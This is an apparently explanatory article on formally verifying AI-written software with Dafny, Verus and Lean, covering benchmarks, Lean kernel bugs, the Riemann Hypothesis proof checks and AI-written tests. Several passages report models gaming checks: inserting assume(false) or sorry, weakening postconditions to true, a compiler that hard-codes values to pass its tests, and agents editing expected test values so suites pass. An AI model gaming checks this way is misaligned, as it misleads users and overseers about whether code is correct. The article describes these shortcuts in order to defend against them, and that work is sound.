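The theorem is that, for any non-empty list, the result is in the list and every x in the list is at most the result. These are the same two requirements as in Dafny. To prove them, a person or a model uses tactics, which are commands that construct parts of the proof, sometimes after a long search. The tactics produce an explicit proof, and Lean's kernel checks every step. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, writes in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that such a kernel needs only a few thousand lines of code. Other programmers can write their own versions and compare the results. Mistakes in the tactics or the model don't matter, because the kernel rejects any proof with a faulty step.

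ImperialViolet gives a small example from a program that unpacks compressed files. The code reads the first byte of a block, which would be an error if the block were empty, so Lean requires a proof that it isn't. The proof is that the block has exactly the length its header implies, and that length is always one for this type of block.

The user's own work is to read the specification.

| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
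|---|---|---|---|
| Language of the code | Dafny, which its compiler can turn into others, such as Python | Rust | Lean, or a Lean translation of the original program |
| What decides whether the proof succeeds | Automatic solver | Automatic solver | Kernel |
| What the user must read | Preconditions, postconditions and every definition they use | The same | The theorem, every definition it uses, and the list of axioms |
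| What the user can skip | The body of the code and the invariants | The same | The body of the code and the proof |

Lean accepts axioms without proof, so it matters which ones a proof uses. A model could also switch off part of the check. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025) lists several ways to do this. In Verus, `assume(false)` tells the verifier to assume something false, from which anything follows. In Lean, `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. A model that can edit the specification could also replace the postcondition with `true`, which every program satisfies. Users can prevent this by letting the model change only the code and the proof, and by having a tool reject these shortcuts automatically.

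A proof in Lean is also easier to recheck. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* that anyone can recheck a Lean proof from the file alone, whereas a pass in Verus is a result from its solver that nobody can recheck outside Verus. They sell a verifier based on Lean, but the distinction is real, because users of Dafny or Verus rely on the solver being right, and solvers are much larger than Lean's kernel.

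### How much AI could prove in 2025

Bursuc and colleagues use "vericoding" to mean having a model write both a program and a proof from a formal specification. In September 2025 they published 12,504 specifications, with 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. They tested nine models on a large, quality-checked part of the collection. The models usually got five attempts per task and saw the error messages after each failure.

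| | Solved by at least one of nine models | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus | 44% | 31% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 27% | 18% (GPT-5) |

People usually quote the first column, which counts a task as solved if any of the nine models solves it. This count is legitimate because the checker identifies the valid proof, but achieving it means paying for all nine models. A user with one model should expect a result closer to the second column.

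*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) shows that the best single model's success rate at verifying existing Dafny programs rose from 68% to 89% in about a year. The claim that it rose to 96% compares the best earlier model with all the newer models combined. In these tasks, the models only add hints, such as invariants, to the programs.

Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small random sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poorly translated from another language. So in about a quarter of the sample, the model had written a valid proof of something other than what the benchmark's designers intended.

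The three languages also had different sets of tasks, so the table doesn't show how much harder Lean is. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) specifies the same 77 classical algorithms in all three. GPT-5.3 Codex, with eight rounds of repair, solved 33 in Dafny but only nine each in Verus and Lean. *AlgoVeri* reports that some solutions pass the verifier without following the instructions. Excluding these lowered Gemini 3 Flash's Dafny score by about 15 percentage points.

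### How much AI could prove by October 2026

VeriContest, a benchmark from May 2026, separates the parts of the job. It consists of programming-contest problems in Rust, with specifications for Verus that experts have reviewed. According to Serbanuta and colleagues, the best model in the original evaluation, GPT-5.5, had these results on its first attempt:

| What the model had to write | Success |
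|---|---|
| The code | 92% |
| The specification, from the description | 48% |
| The proof, given the specification and the code | 14% |
| All three, from the description | 5% |

Five months later, Serbanuta and colleagues reported proofs for all 1,007 problems, including 61 that the original evaluation had left out. They translated each program and its specification into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them in about 35 hours. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run cost $1,792.

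Lean was not the main reason for the improvement. Opus 5.5 also proved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest existing Verus proofs when it worked in Verus. It succeeded on the first attempt for only 18 and needed the verifier's error messages for the rest. Newer models matter too. Under the same conditions, Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none of the theorems it tried from a sample of ten, while its successor Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at most settings.

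The existing Verus proofs were public before Opus 5.5 came out, so it may have memorized some of them. No Lean proofs of these theorems existed, though it could still have memorized a useful invariant. The researchers also had to check that their translations of the specifications were faithful. The benchmark's test suites confirmed 658 translations, and AI agents checked the other 349, in some groups only by sampling. For 27 problems, the researchers had to re-encode part of the code or the specification, for example by replacing a hash map (a structure for fast lookup) with a plain list.

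*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) reports similar progress from Amazon Web Services. The system runs Anthropic's Fable 5 as many agents that can pass parts of a proof to one another. It settled all 189 tasks in VERINA, a Lean collection that is also part of the vericoding benchmark. The nine models of 2025 had together solved only 25% of those tasks. That comparison exaggerates the progress, because the earlier models had to write the code as well as the proof, and the newer system also got credit for proving that a statement was false.

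The same researchers built a harder set of tasks from Rust programs, where proofs must handle details such as numbers that grow too large for their type. The system proved 1,054 of 2,000 statements within 30 minutes each. Some of the statements were deliberately false, so the share it could either prove or disprove may be higher.

Contest problems are short and usually involve a single function. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 projects modelled on real software, each with several modules, and 2,705 specifications in total. The agents had to write the code and prove that it met every specification. The best agent completed 27 projects, but it proved none of the specifications in the hardest ones. Failures were concentrated among properties that depended on several modules at once. Ye and colleagues found that agents tried to prove each specification separately instead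 of building general results they could reuse.

The model started from a given formal specification in every proof task described so far, except the VeriContest task that combined all three parts. In April 2026, Erfan and colleagues instead gave seven open-weight models ordinary-language descriptions of 11 contest problems and asked for a specification, a program and a proof in Dafny. With only the description, almost every attempt failed. When the researchers also supplied the function's name and inputs, and let the models see Dafny's error messages, Gemma 4 31B produced verified programs for ten of the 11 problems.

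With so few problems, the model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 59% to nearly 100%. The model also wrote its own specification, so a program could pass verification because the specification required too little. Erfan and colleagues therefore ran the verified programs on tests from uDebug, a site where contest programmers share difficult inputs. Without such a check, a valid proof shows only that the program matches the model's interpretation of the request.

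### De Moura's case for proof as the normal check

In February 2026, de Moura argued that proof should become the normal check on AI-written software because models write code faster than people can review it. He points out that two years of human review failed to catch Heartbleed, a bug that exposed private data across the internet. In his view, more reviewers would not solve the problem, so checking code has to become as automatic as writing it.

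De Moura then argues that tests can't fill the gap alone, because a system can learn to satisfy any fixed set of tests. His example is a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote in two weeks for under $20,000. He says it hard-codes values to pass its test suite. He accepts that testing takes few resources and finds many bugs, but a proof covers every input.

People have long known this, but cost held them back. De Moura argues that if models can write proofs cheaply, that reason for leaving software unproved disappears. He expects engineers to spend more time on specifications. A simple, slow program can often serve as the specification, and the model then writes a fast version and proves that both always give the same results. He also wants the checker to be open source and independent of the company that sells the AI, since a company that supplies both has a conflict of interest.

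De Moura has an interest in the outcome too, because he prefers Lean to solver-based tools such as Dafny. But the VeriContest results support his prediction about cost, since a proof for a short function now costs about a few dollars.

His claim that nobody can game a proof is true only for a fixed specification. He gives the example of encryption code whose running time depends on the secret key, which lets an attacker work out the key by timing the code. A proof would expose this flaw only if someone had thought to write the specification to require constant running time.

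He also expects verified components to fit together reliably, because each one comes with a proof of how it behaves. They will if their specifications cover everything the components need from one another. The agents in the Vero study had the most trouble proving properties that span several modules.

### What proof still costs

For decades, the largest cost of verifying code was human labour. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system core whose verification took about 11 person-years, according to Erfan and colleagues. The blogger ImperialViolet recalls that the seL4 engineers spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming, and wrote over 20 times as many lines of proof as of C code. The same blogger had AI models prove four general properties of a table used for decompression, which took about 20 minutes and a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription.

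Writing the specification is now the harder part. Metz notes in the New York Times that someone must first formally specify how an application should behave, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong in real use. Most existing software has no formal specification, and the people who knew why it behaves as it does may have left. Serbanuta and colleagues say they don't yet know how far their results apply to customers' software, where the specification has to be written from scratch.

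Existing systems also use features that the tools handle badly. Ganguly and colleagues excluded programs with hash tables or with data that several parts of the program can change freely. Code size is another obstacle. Microsoft's *About the Leaderboard*, which describes two sets of proof tasks for Verus, reports that tasks based on textbook algorithms average about 30 lines of code, while those from real verified systems average 950.

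Concurrency, where several processes run at the same time, makes proofs harder still. Suppose an account holds €100 and two withdrawals of €80 arrive together. If both processes read the balance before either updates it, both withdrawals go through. A function that is correct on its own can fail when two copies run at once, so the proof must cover every order in which their steps can mix, and two processes with ten steps each have 184,756 possible orders.

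Researchers have made progress in verifying the designs that underlie programs. De Moura describes Veil, a tool built on Lean that has verified protocols that many computers use to reach agreement. In one case, its developers found an inconsistency in an earlier verification that two other tools had missed. But a proof about a protocol doesn't cover the program that implements it.

Verified programs can also be slow. Specifications usually define the correct output but not how fast the program must produce it, and simple methods are easier to prove correct. In *AxDafny* (2026), an AI system produced verified Dafny programs for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty contest problems. The researchers translated these into Python and ran the contest's own tests. Only six passed, while 44 ran out of time and two ran out of memory, with no wrong answers recorded. Python is itself slow, so the choice of method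 explains only part of this. ImperialViolet's decompressor, written directly in Lean, was ten times slower than the standard tool.

De Moura's remedy is to prove that a fast version matches the slow one, which requires a second proof. A specification could instead require a certain speed, but few do, and users can measure speed with ordinary tests.

Finally, proofs need upkeep because changing a program can invalidate its proof and the proofs of other code that depends on it. In the Vero study, agents that rewrote one part of a project sometimes broke proofs elsewhere. De Moura adds that proofs that depend on a solver often break when the solver is updated, even if the program hasn't changed. Models could make upkeep cheaper by repairing the proofs after each change. At the average cost in the VeriContest run, redoing 1,000 proofs from scratch would cost about $1,350. None of the studies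 above followed a large verified system through years of changes.

### What companies had verified by late 2026

Companies had mostly verified small components on which a lot of other software depends.

| Software | Who verified it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar, which decides who may access what | AWS, in Lean | Verified, according to de Moura |
| Hardware encryption libraries | Intel, in Dafny | In use, according to Erfan and colleagues |
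| SymCrypt, an encryption library | Microsoft, in Lean | In progress in February 2026 |
| Rust packages for the Solana blockchain | Serbanuta and colleagues, in Lean | Work under way since June 2026 |
| The messaging app Signal | Tegmark's group and the Beneficial AI Foundation | In progress in November 2025 |

De Moura also cites an AI-written version of the compression library zlib, with a proof that decompressing a file always restores the original.

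These components suit formal proof because their jobs are narrow and well defined, they change slowly, and a single mistake can harm millions of people. Signal is the most ambitious item on the list because it is a whole application. Metz reports that the startups &Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, hope to use Lean to verify the world's software, but he names no finished product that any of them has verified.

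## What a proof still leaves to trust

With a valid proof, the user no longer has to trust the model, but the proof applies to the running program only if other things are also correct. These form the trusted base. The table lists them and shows how a fault in each could break `Largest`, the verified function from the last section.

| Part of the trusted base | How `Largest` could still go wrong |
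|---|---|
| The statement | The postcondition requires only that the result be in the array, so a program that returns the first element satisfies it |
| Axioms and escape clauses | The proof assumes the hard step instead of proving it |
| The checker | A bug in Dafny or its solver lets a false step through |
| The compiler and runtime | The compiler turns a correct comparison into the wrong machine instruction |
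| The code around it | An unverified part of the program passes in an empty array, which the precondition rules out |

A model may have written the statement or the surrounding code, but the user can still examine both without knowing how the model works.

### Proofs that establish very little

In the earlier sorting example, a program that always returned an empty list satisfied a weak specification. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI-written proofs have this kind of defect. It distinguishes three "failure surfaces", illustrated here with a function that should return the largest number in a list.

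| Surface | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| A | Does the verifier accept the program? | The proof has a gap |
| B | Does the proof refer to the specification? | A separate file defines "largest" correctly, but the function has no postcondition that uses the definition |
| C | Does the specification match the user's request? | The definition accepts any number that isn't negative, so the function can return 0 for [5, 3, 7] |

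Their first experiment repeated a method by Li and colleagues, in which a model writes a program in Dafny and a compiler turns it into Python. The experiment used Claude Opus 4.7 on tasks from three collections of exercises.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
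| Accepted programs whose postcondition refers to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The likely cause is the example in the prompt, which Vempaty and colleagues copied from Li and colleagues. The example shows a function with no postcondition and a main program that lists some expected results. Dafny assumes these results during the proof and checks them only when the program runs. So for most of the accepted programs, Dafny had proved little more than that they stop and never read outside an array.

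Of the 1,640 HumanEval programs, Dafny accepted 1,625, but only 1,270 passed the stricter tests of HumanEval+. At least 355 accepted programs therefore failed. Even if all 15 rejected programs were wrong, Dafny accepted 96% of the wrong ones. A correct program was thus at most 1.04 times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, so Dafny's acceptance was almost no evidence of correctness in this setup.

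The 1.9% figure makes the problem look slightly worse than it is. `Largest` would fail on surface B too, because its postcondition is written out in full instead of naming a separate definition. Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge that a meaningful postcondition can fail this check and an empty one can pass it. The 5.3% figure is stronger evidence, because nobody can prove what a program computes without a postcondition.

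In the second experiment, the researchers used their own system, VCG, which rejects any proof that doesn't refer to the specification. They then ran hidden tests on the verified programs. On a Rust version of MBPP, 124 of 1,080 failed (11.5%), and on part of VeriContest, 229 of 1,545 failed (14.8%). Some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust or from faulty tests, so the rates are only a rough measure of surface C.

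For the 1,316 VeriContest programs that passed the hidden tests, Vempaty and colleagues also checked the specifications, partly by trying them on right and wrong outputs. Only 535 specifications passed. A user who took "verified" to mean "correct" would have been right about 85% of the time on these tasks, but usually not because of the proof. Both experiments used a single model, so the rates for other models may differ.

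### What fuzzing found in lean-zip

lean-zip is the AI-written version of the compression library zlib mentioned in the last section. Ten AI agents wrote it in Lean and proved theorems about it. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, a talk from March, summed up the result as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input."

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* quotes one of the main theorems. For any data smaller than a gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing it gives back the original. A pair of functions that left all data unchanged would satisfy this theorem too, so other theorems have to establish that lean-zip follows the compression format. The theorem also applies only to files that lean-zip itself compressed, while an attacker would send a different kind of file.

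The blogger set a Claude agent to attack the code. He first removed the theorems and documentation because he thought the agent might give up early if it knew the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers with memory-error detection tools for about 19 hours and made 48 attack files by hand. In 105,823,818 executions, it found no memory error in the verified code, but it found two faults elsewhere.

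One was in the Lean runtime, the code that every Lean program relies on for tasks such as reserving memory. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. A 156-byte ZIP file can list the size of its contents as 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the largest number that fits in 64 bits. Adding 24 makes the number wrap round, as in the OCaml factorial program, so the runtime reserves only 23 bytes. The program then tries to read a vast amount of data into that space and can overwrite the memory next to it. Every version of Lean 4 up to that time had this fault.

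The other fault was in lean-zip's ZIP archive reader, a part of the code that nobody had proved anything about. It requested as much memory as the file specified, without checking that amount against the file's actual size. A tiny file could therefore crash the program, an attack called a denial of service.

The clean fuzzing result for the verified code is impressive, but it is mainly evidence about memory errors, since fuzzers seldom detect wrong output. The Lean language also prevents many memory errors even without a proof about compression, and the agent itself credited the language. The rule of three can't be used here to bound the failure rate in real use, because the fuzzers generated inputs to trigger faults and did not sample them from real use.

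kirancodes.me compares the result with CompCert, a partly verified C compiler. Random testing in 2011 found no bugs in its verified optimisation steps but did find some in its unverified front end. A user with limited time for testing should therefore spend most of it on the parts without proofs, especially where outside data enters the program.

A proof can also be about a translation of the code instead of the code itself. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes work on encryption code for the Ethereum Foundation. Tools translate the Rust code into Lean, AI systems write the proofs, and Lean's kernel checks them. But the program that runs is compiled from the original Rust code, so if the translation gets a Rust operation wrong, the kernel checks a proof about a different program.

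### A short false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Every proof in Lean rests on axioms, and a command lists the ones a theorem uses. Three axioms are standard. According to the Lean manual, a missing proof, marked `sorry`, appears in the list as an additional axiom, as does any assumption the author has added.

In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed why this list matters. It presented a false proof that Lean's editor marked with blue ticks, which mean a proof is complete. The theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. The false proof fitted into a screenshot, while Anthropic (2026) needed about 13 million lines for its Lean version of a real proof.

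The false proof relied on a disagreement between Lean's two ways of computing a value. Lean can follow the logical definition step by step, or it can compile the definition and run it, which is faster. If a proof uses the faster way, Lean adds the result as an axiom. For a one-byte piece of a string at an extremely large position, the logical definition of the function that extracts the piece gave an empty string, but the compiled code gave the whole string. Lean could therefore prove that the same piece was both empty and not empty, and from that contradiction it could prove any statement.

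The kernel worked correctly, but the proof relied on a false axiom. This was visible in the list of axioms, which had a fourth entry for the compiled computation. The Lean team fixed the memory error behind the bug about three hours after the report, and removed the remaining disagreement within five days. A user who accepts such an axiom adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base. According to Lean's manual, external checkers can't check these proofs because they have no access to the compiler.

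### Bugs in the checker

Other bugs in 2026 did affect the kernel. On 22 July, Lean fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). To exploit it, an attacker had to run malicious code in the same process as the kernel, and such code could already deceive Lean in simpler ways.

The next bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving a positive whole number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, always eventually produces 1. Both Lean and nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, accepted the false proof, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts.

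The kernel had failed to check part of the definitions of certain complicated data types. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-72844*, an entry in the US government's database of security flaws, a false proof that used this bug needed no axioms, so the axiom list would not have revealed it. nanoda did not have the same bug. But according to Lean's release notes (2026), one proof can exploit separate bugs in two checkers, and Kumar had demonstrated this with a bug in nanoda. The Lean team pushed a fix an hour after it received a report on 28 July, according to the team's account quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

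In August, Lean (2026) published version 4.33.1 with fixes for several more problems:

- The kernel sometimes misjudged whether an expression was a proposition. nanoda accepted the resulting false proof too.
- The kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons in a way that could change the outcome of later ones. An OpenAI agent produced two false proofs from this bug, and nanoda rejected both.
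- The runtime kept count of how often a program used each object, and the count could grow too large for its 32 bits. On a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could turn this into a false proof.
- Older versions of a library for arithmetic with large numbers had bugs that could lead Lean to wrong results.

The last two problems were outside the kernel's own code, but a checker is also a program, so its runtime and libraries must be correct.

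Solver-based verifiers such as Dafny and Verus have the same weakness. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced overflow check in the solver cvc5 that could have invalidated proofs about encryption programs.

Lean's manual classifies AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as potentially malicious, so users should check them as if the author were trying to deceive them. Breitner, who works on Lean, is less worried in *Riemann con leche* (2026). He has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. But some coding agents have gamed faulty tests unprompted, and an agent that keeps trying until a checker accepts its proof is in a similar position. Treating the proof as hostile takes little extra effort, since the additional checks are automatic.

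### Several checkers, some of them proved

The manual of Lean sets out four levels of checking:

| Check | What it adds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Blue ticks in the editor | The kernel has accepted the proof | An imported file may contain a missing proof or an added axiom |
| List of axioms | Reveals both of these | Malicious code may have bypassed the normal check |
| lean4checker | Runs the stored proofs through the kernel again | An attacker may have tampered with the stored files, or used a kernel bug |
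| comparator | Builds the proof in a sandbox, compares the theorem with the user's own statement, and can run other checkers | The statement may be wrong, the sandbox may leak, or all the checkers may share a bug |

Building a Lean proof runs code that the proof's author wrote, so comparator builds it in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which a program can't affect the rest of the computer. It then exports the proof as plain data and checks it outside the sandbox.

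Separate checkers help because different people write them in different languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in all the others. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection, had 36 checkers by December 2026, according to Breitner. But checkers can still share a bug, and the proposition bug affected both Lean's kernel and nanoda. More checkers also wouldn't help if the fault were in Lean's logic, because they would all correctly apply the same faulty rules.

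Breitner therefore wrote con-leche, a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. The proof is relative to set theory, so con-leche can be wrong only if the usual foundations of mathematics are inconsistent or something in its trusted base fails. That base includes Lean's runtime and the Lean compiler used to build con-leche. nanoda has no such proof, but it doesn't depend on Lean's compiler or runtime, so a user gains by running both checkers.

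### How mathematicians certified the Riemann Hypothesis

The most demanding use of these checks so far began on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had produced with Claude in about six weeks. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely related to the distribution of prime numbers. In 1859, Riemann proposed that all the function's zeros, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on, are complex numbers with real part 1/2.

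Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis had 17 million lines in 175,187 files, and he couldn't vouch for every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he said he was publishing the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. The next day, before anyone could have read the whole proof, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, declared "full confidence" in it.

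The Lean and Mathlib communities explained their reasons in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The statement applies four criteria published in a blog post on 12 November, before the proof was public.

1. The statement is correct. Alpöge's theorem uses Mathlib's own definition of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had checked.
2. The library compiles. Dozens of people built it without errors and obtained the same exported proof file.
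3. The code proves that statement. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel, con-leche, a second proved checker called con-ron, and several other independent checkers accepted the exported proof. The export contains no code that could run, so nothing malicious in the source files could influence these checks.

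The first criterion is the only one that needs mathematical judgement. Mathlib defines the Riemann hypothesis as the statement that if zeta is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The definition excludes 1 because zeta has no ordinary value there. A reader must also trust Mathlib's definitions of zeta and of the complex numbers.

A theorem's name doesn't show what was proved. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can call a complicated statement `TheRiemannHypothesis`, or redefine ordinary numbers so that a different claim looks familiar. Mathlib's version of the hypothesis was safe from such tricks because it was older than the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it 16 months earlier. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland,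 2026) also confirmed that the Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his checks on the day of the release. The theorem depended only on the three standard axioms. nanoda accepted the exported proof in 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. Another checker, lean4lean, accepted all 175,187 files, though five needed a higher step limit. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron declined to check the proof, rather than rejecting it, because they didn't support one of its data types.

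The proof was built with Lean 4.33.1, which had the August kernel fixes but still had the string bug used in the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. This proof did not exploit the bug in the same way, because that would have added a fourth axiom to its list of three.

Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, which is made by the company whose model helped write the proof. This would be a concern if his log were the only evidence, but Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* describes a separate build on a machine with no network connection, which reproduced all 61.6 billion bytes of the exported proof. Anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat this build.

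The joint statement of 21 November lists Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the exported proof, but ENTER.CO reports that Sutherland's run of that check was still running on 22 November. Someone else's run may have finished first. In any case, the kernel had already accepted every file separately.

Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that Sutherland also checked the statement by testing whether he could use the theorem to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. A subtle mistake in Mathlib's definition would probably have caused problems in those proofs.

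Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct", but said that no human understands it yet. People still want to understand it, and the Clay Mathematics Institute will award its million-dollar prize for a solution only after the proof has been published, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. But people could be confident that the theorem is true without understanding the proof or the model that produced it.

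### What does not carry over to ordinary software

Few programs have a specification as well established as Mathlib's definition of the Riemann Hypothesis. Mathematicians had agreed on what the hypothesis means for well over a century, and experts had checked its formal version before anyone had a proof. A company that orders payroll software has to write its own specification, often in the same week as the program and perhaps with the same model. Vempaty and colleagues found that in most of the failures, the code passed verification but the specification was missing or wrong.

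Some software comes closer to having a reliable specification. Encryption methods and file formats have published standards that many people have studied, and a rewrite can use the old program as its specification. Even then, someone has to translate the standard into logic, and the proof may cover only part of the program, as in lean-zip.

A theorem also doesn't have to run as software. Once checkers accept a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, nobody needs to compile it for customers, run it on files from strangers or keep it fast. Both faults in lean-zip were in parts that a mathematical theorem doesn't have. A theorem stays true, whereas a payroll program and its specification must change when the tax rules do.

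Most programs will not get as much attention as the Riemann proof, on which dozens of volunteers, some with very powerful computers, spent a day. But the tools they used work for any Lean theorem, and the second, third and fourth criteria need little human effort. A user can write the statement in a file that the model cannot edit. The user should then test the statement on outputs known to be right and wrong, because no checker can determine whether the statement matches the request. After that, the user can run comparator on the model's proof with at least one external checker.

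For the payroll program, the statement might be the earlier one-line rule that all payments add up to the amount leaving the company's account. The same checks could show that the program follows this rule for every possible payroll, but a program that paid one employee's salary to another would still satisfy it.

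## AI-written tests, AI reviewers and how far checks add up

Few users will write a formal statement for a proof checker. It is much easier to ask one model for tests and another to review the code. Both take minutes, cost little and require no knowledge of programming. They can also keep pace with a model that writes code all day, which human reviewers can't.

An AI that checks code can repeat the mistake of the AI that wrote it. Suppose the owner of the online shop asks for free delivery "over €50" but wants an order of exactly €50 to qualify. One model writes `total > 50`. A second model gets the same request and writes a test that checks for a €5 delivery fee on an order of €50.00. A third compares the code with the request and finds nothing wrong. Every check passes, but customers who spend exactly €50 still pay for delivery.

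### How good AI-written tests are

Many AI-written tests don't run at all. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) had four models write 14,320 test files for 895 unusually complex Java functions. Of these, 90% compiled and 80% ran without failing. But 1,073 files contained only a placeholder test that checks whether true is true. Excluding the placeholders and a few unclassified cases left 72% of all the files usable. The share was 87% for GPT-5.4 and 35% for Qwen3-Coder-30B, a smaller open model.

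Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, found an even wider range. They collected 4,000 test suites for 100 Python classes (a class groups data with the functions that use it). Only 16.5% of the suites from the worst of ten model configurations ran, compared with 77.8% from the best, GPT-5.2 with extra reasoning. Part of this range reflects the set-up, as most of Claude's failures happened because it copied a wrongly capitalised class name from the prompt. A suite that doesn't run is a fairly harmless failure, because the user sees an error message and can ask again.

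The AI-written suites that ran caught between 84% and 96% of planted faults on average, depending on the model and prompt. Human-written suites caught 88%, but they ran on a different selection of the classes, so the figures don't show whether models or people write better tests. Longer suites tended to catch slightly fewer faults, so a large number of tests isn't evidence of a better suite.

Results on whole projects were much worse. In *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2026) generated tests for every class in six Java projects. Nearly 20% of the tests did not compile and almost 43% did not pass. The most effective of the five methods they compared, a plain prompt followed by up to five rounds of repair, caught only 34% of planted faults. Its tests ran only half of the code, so they could not catch faults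 in the rest. The models, such as GPT-4o-mini, were small or old, so current ones would probably do better.

Shi and colleagues found that the usable tests tried both true and false in over 90% of the cases where a function takes such a value, but tried an empty text or list in only 39% of the relevant cases, a missing value in 35% and a negative number in 24%. These shares may be somewhat too low, because the analysis could not determine the value of 29% of the inputs. When GPT-5.4 was told which planted faults its first tests had missed, its next tests covered between 55% and 69% of the relevant cases in each of the three weak categories. So a user who asks for more tests should name the unusual inputs to include.

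The tests' assertions were better than their choice of inputs. When the tests reached a return value that Shi and colleagues had altered, an assertion detected the change 84% of the time. The figure was 63% for changes to the type of error a function reports. It was only 33% for one kind of change to the contents of a returned object, because many tests check little more than whether the function returned an object.

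All of these studies treat the existing code as correct. Shi and colleagues counted 623 test files, or 4% of the total, as wrong because their expected output differed from what the function returned. If the function had contained a fault, some of those tests could have been right.

### Why tests written from faulty code confirm the fault

A model that writes tests from the faulty delivery function can copy the €5 fee for a €50 order from the program, as the careless tester did earlier. Such a test is still useful if a later change breaks the program, but it provides no evidence that the program is correct now.

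Even a correct expectation may later be changed or removed. If the model writes that a €50 order should have no fee, the test fails on the faulty code. An agent told to deliver a passing suite can then change either the code or the expected fee, and changing the fee is easier. In Konstantinou and colleagues' plain method, the model got the errors from each run and corrected its tests, a process that would remove a test that had found a real fault. This may also help explain why the AI-written suites in Hamidi and colleagues' study triggered many faults without detecting them.

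However, a model doesn't always copy the code. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026) collected short programs for which each of eight models had written a test suite that passed fully. They then changed what each program does, typically by editing one line, and asked a fresh session of the same model for new tests. Of the 119,163 new tests, 23,977 failed on the changed program, and 99% of those passed on the original.

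One program counts the different strings in a list, but its changed version ignores the last string. GPT-5.2 wrote a test with ten different strings that expected the answer 10, but the changed program printed 9. Haroon and colleagues count this as a failure by the model because they treat the changed code as the new requirement. But if a user's program skipped the last string by mistake, this test would expose the bug.

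That user would be relying on what the model learned from similar programs. The programs in the study came from a public collection of exercises, and models have probably been trained on many versions of them. A shop's own delivery rule is not in any training data, so a model given only the code has no other source for the right fee.

A failed test was also a poor sign that anything was wrong. When Haroon and colleagues changed programs without altering their behaviour, such as by renaming a variable or adding an empty branch, the average pass rate fell from 100% to 79%, compared with 67% after changes that did alter behaviour. Part of each drop would probably have appeared even if the programs had not been changed, because the researchers had kept only programs on which the model's first tests all passed.

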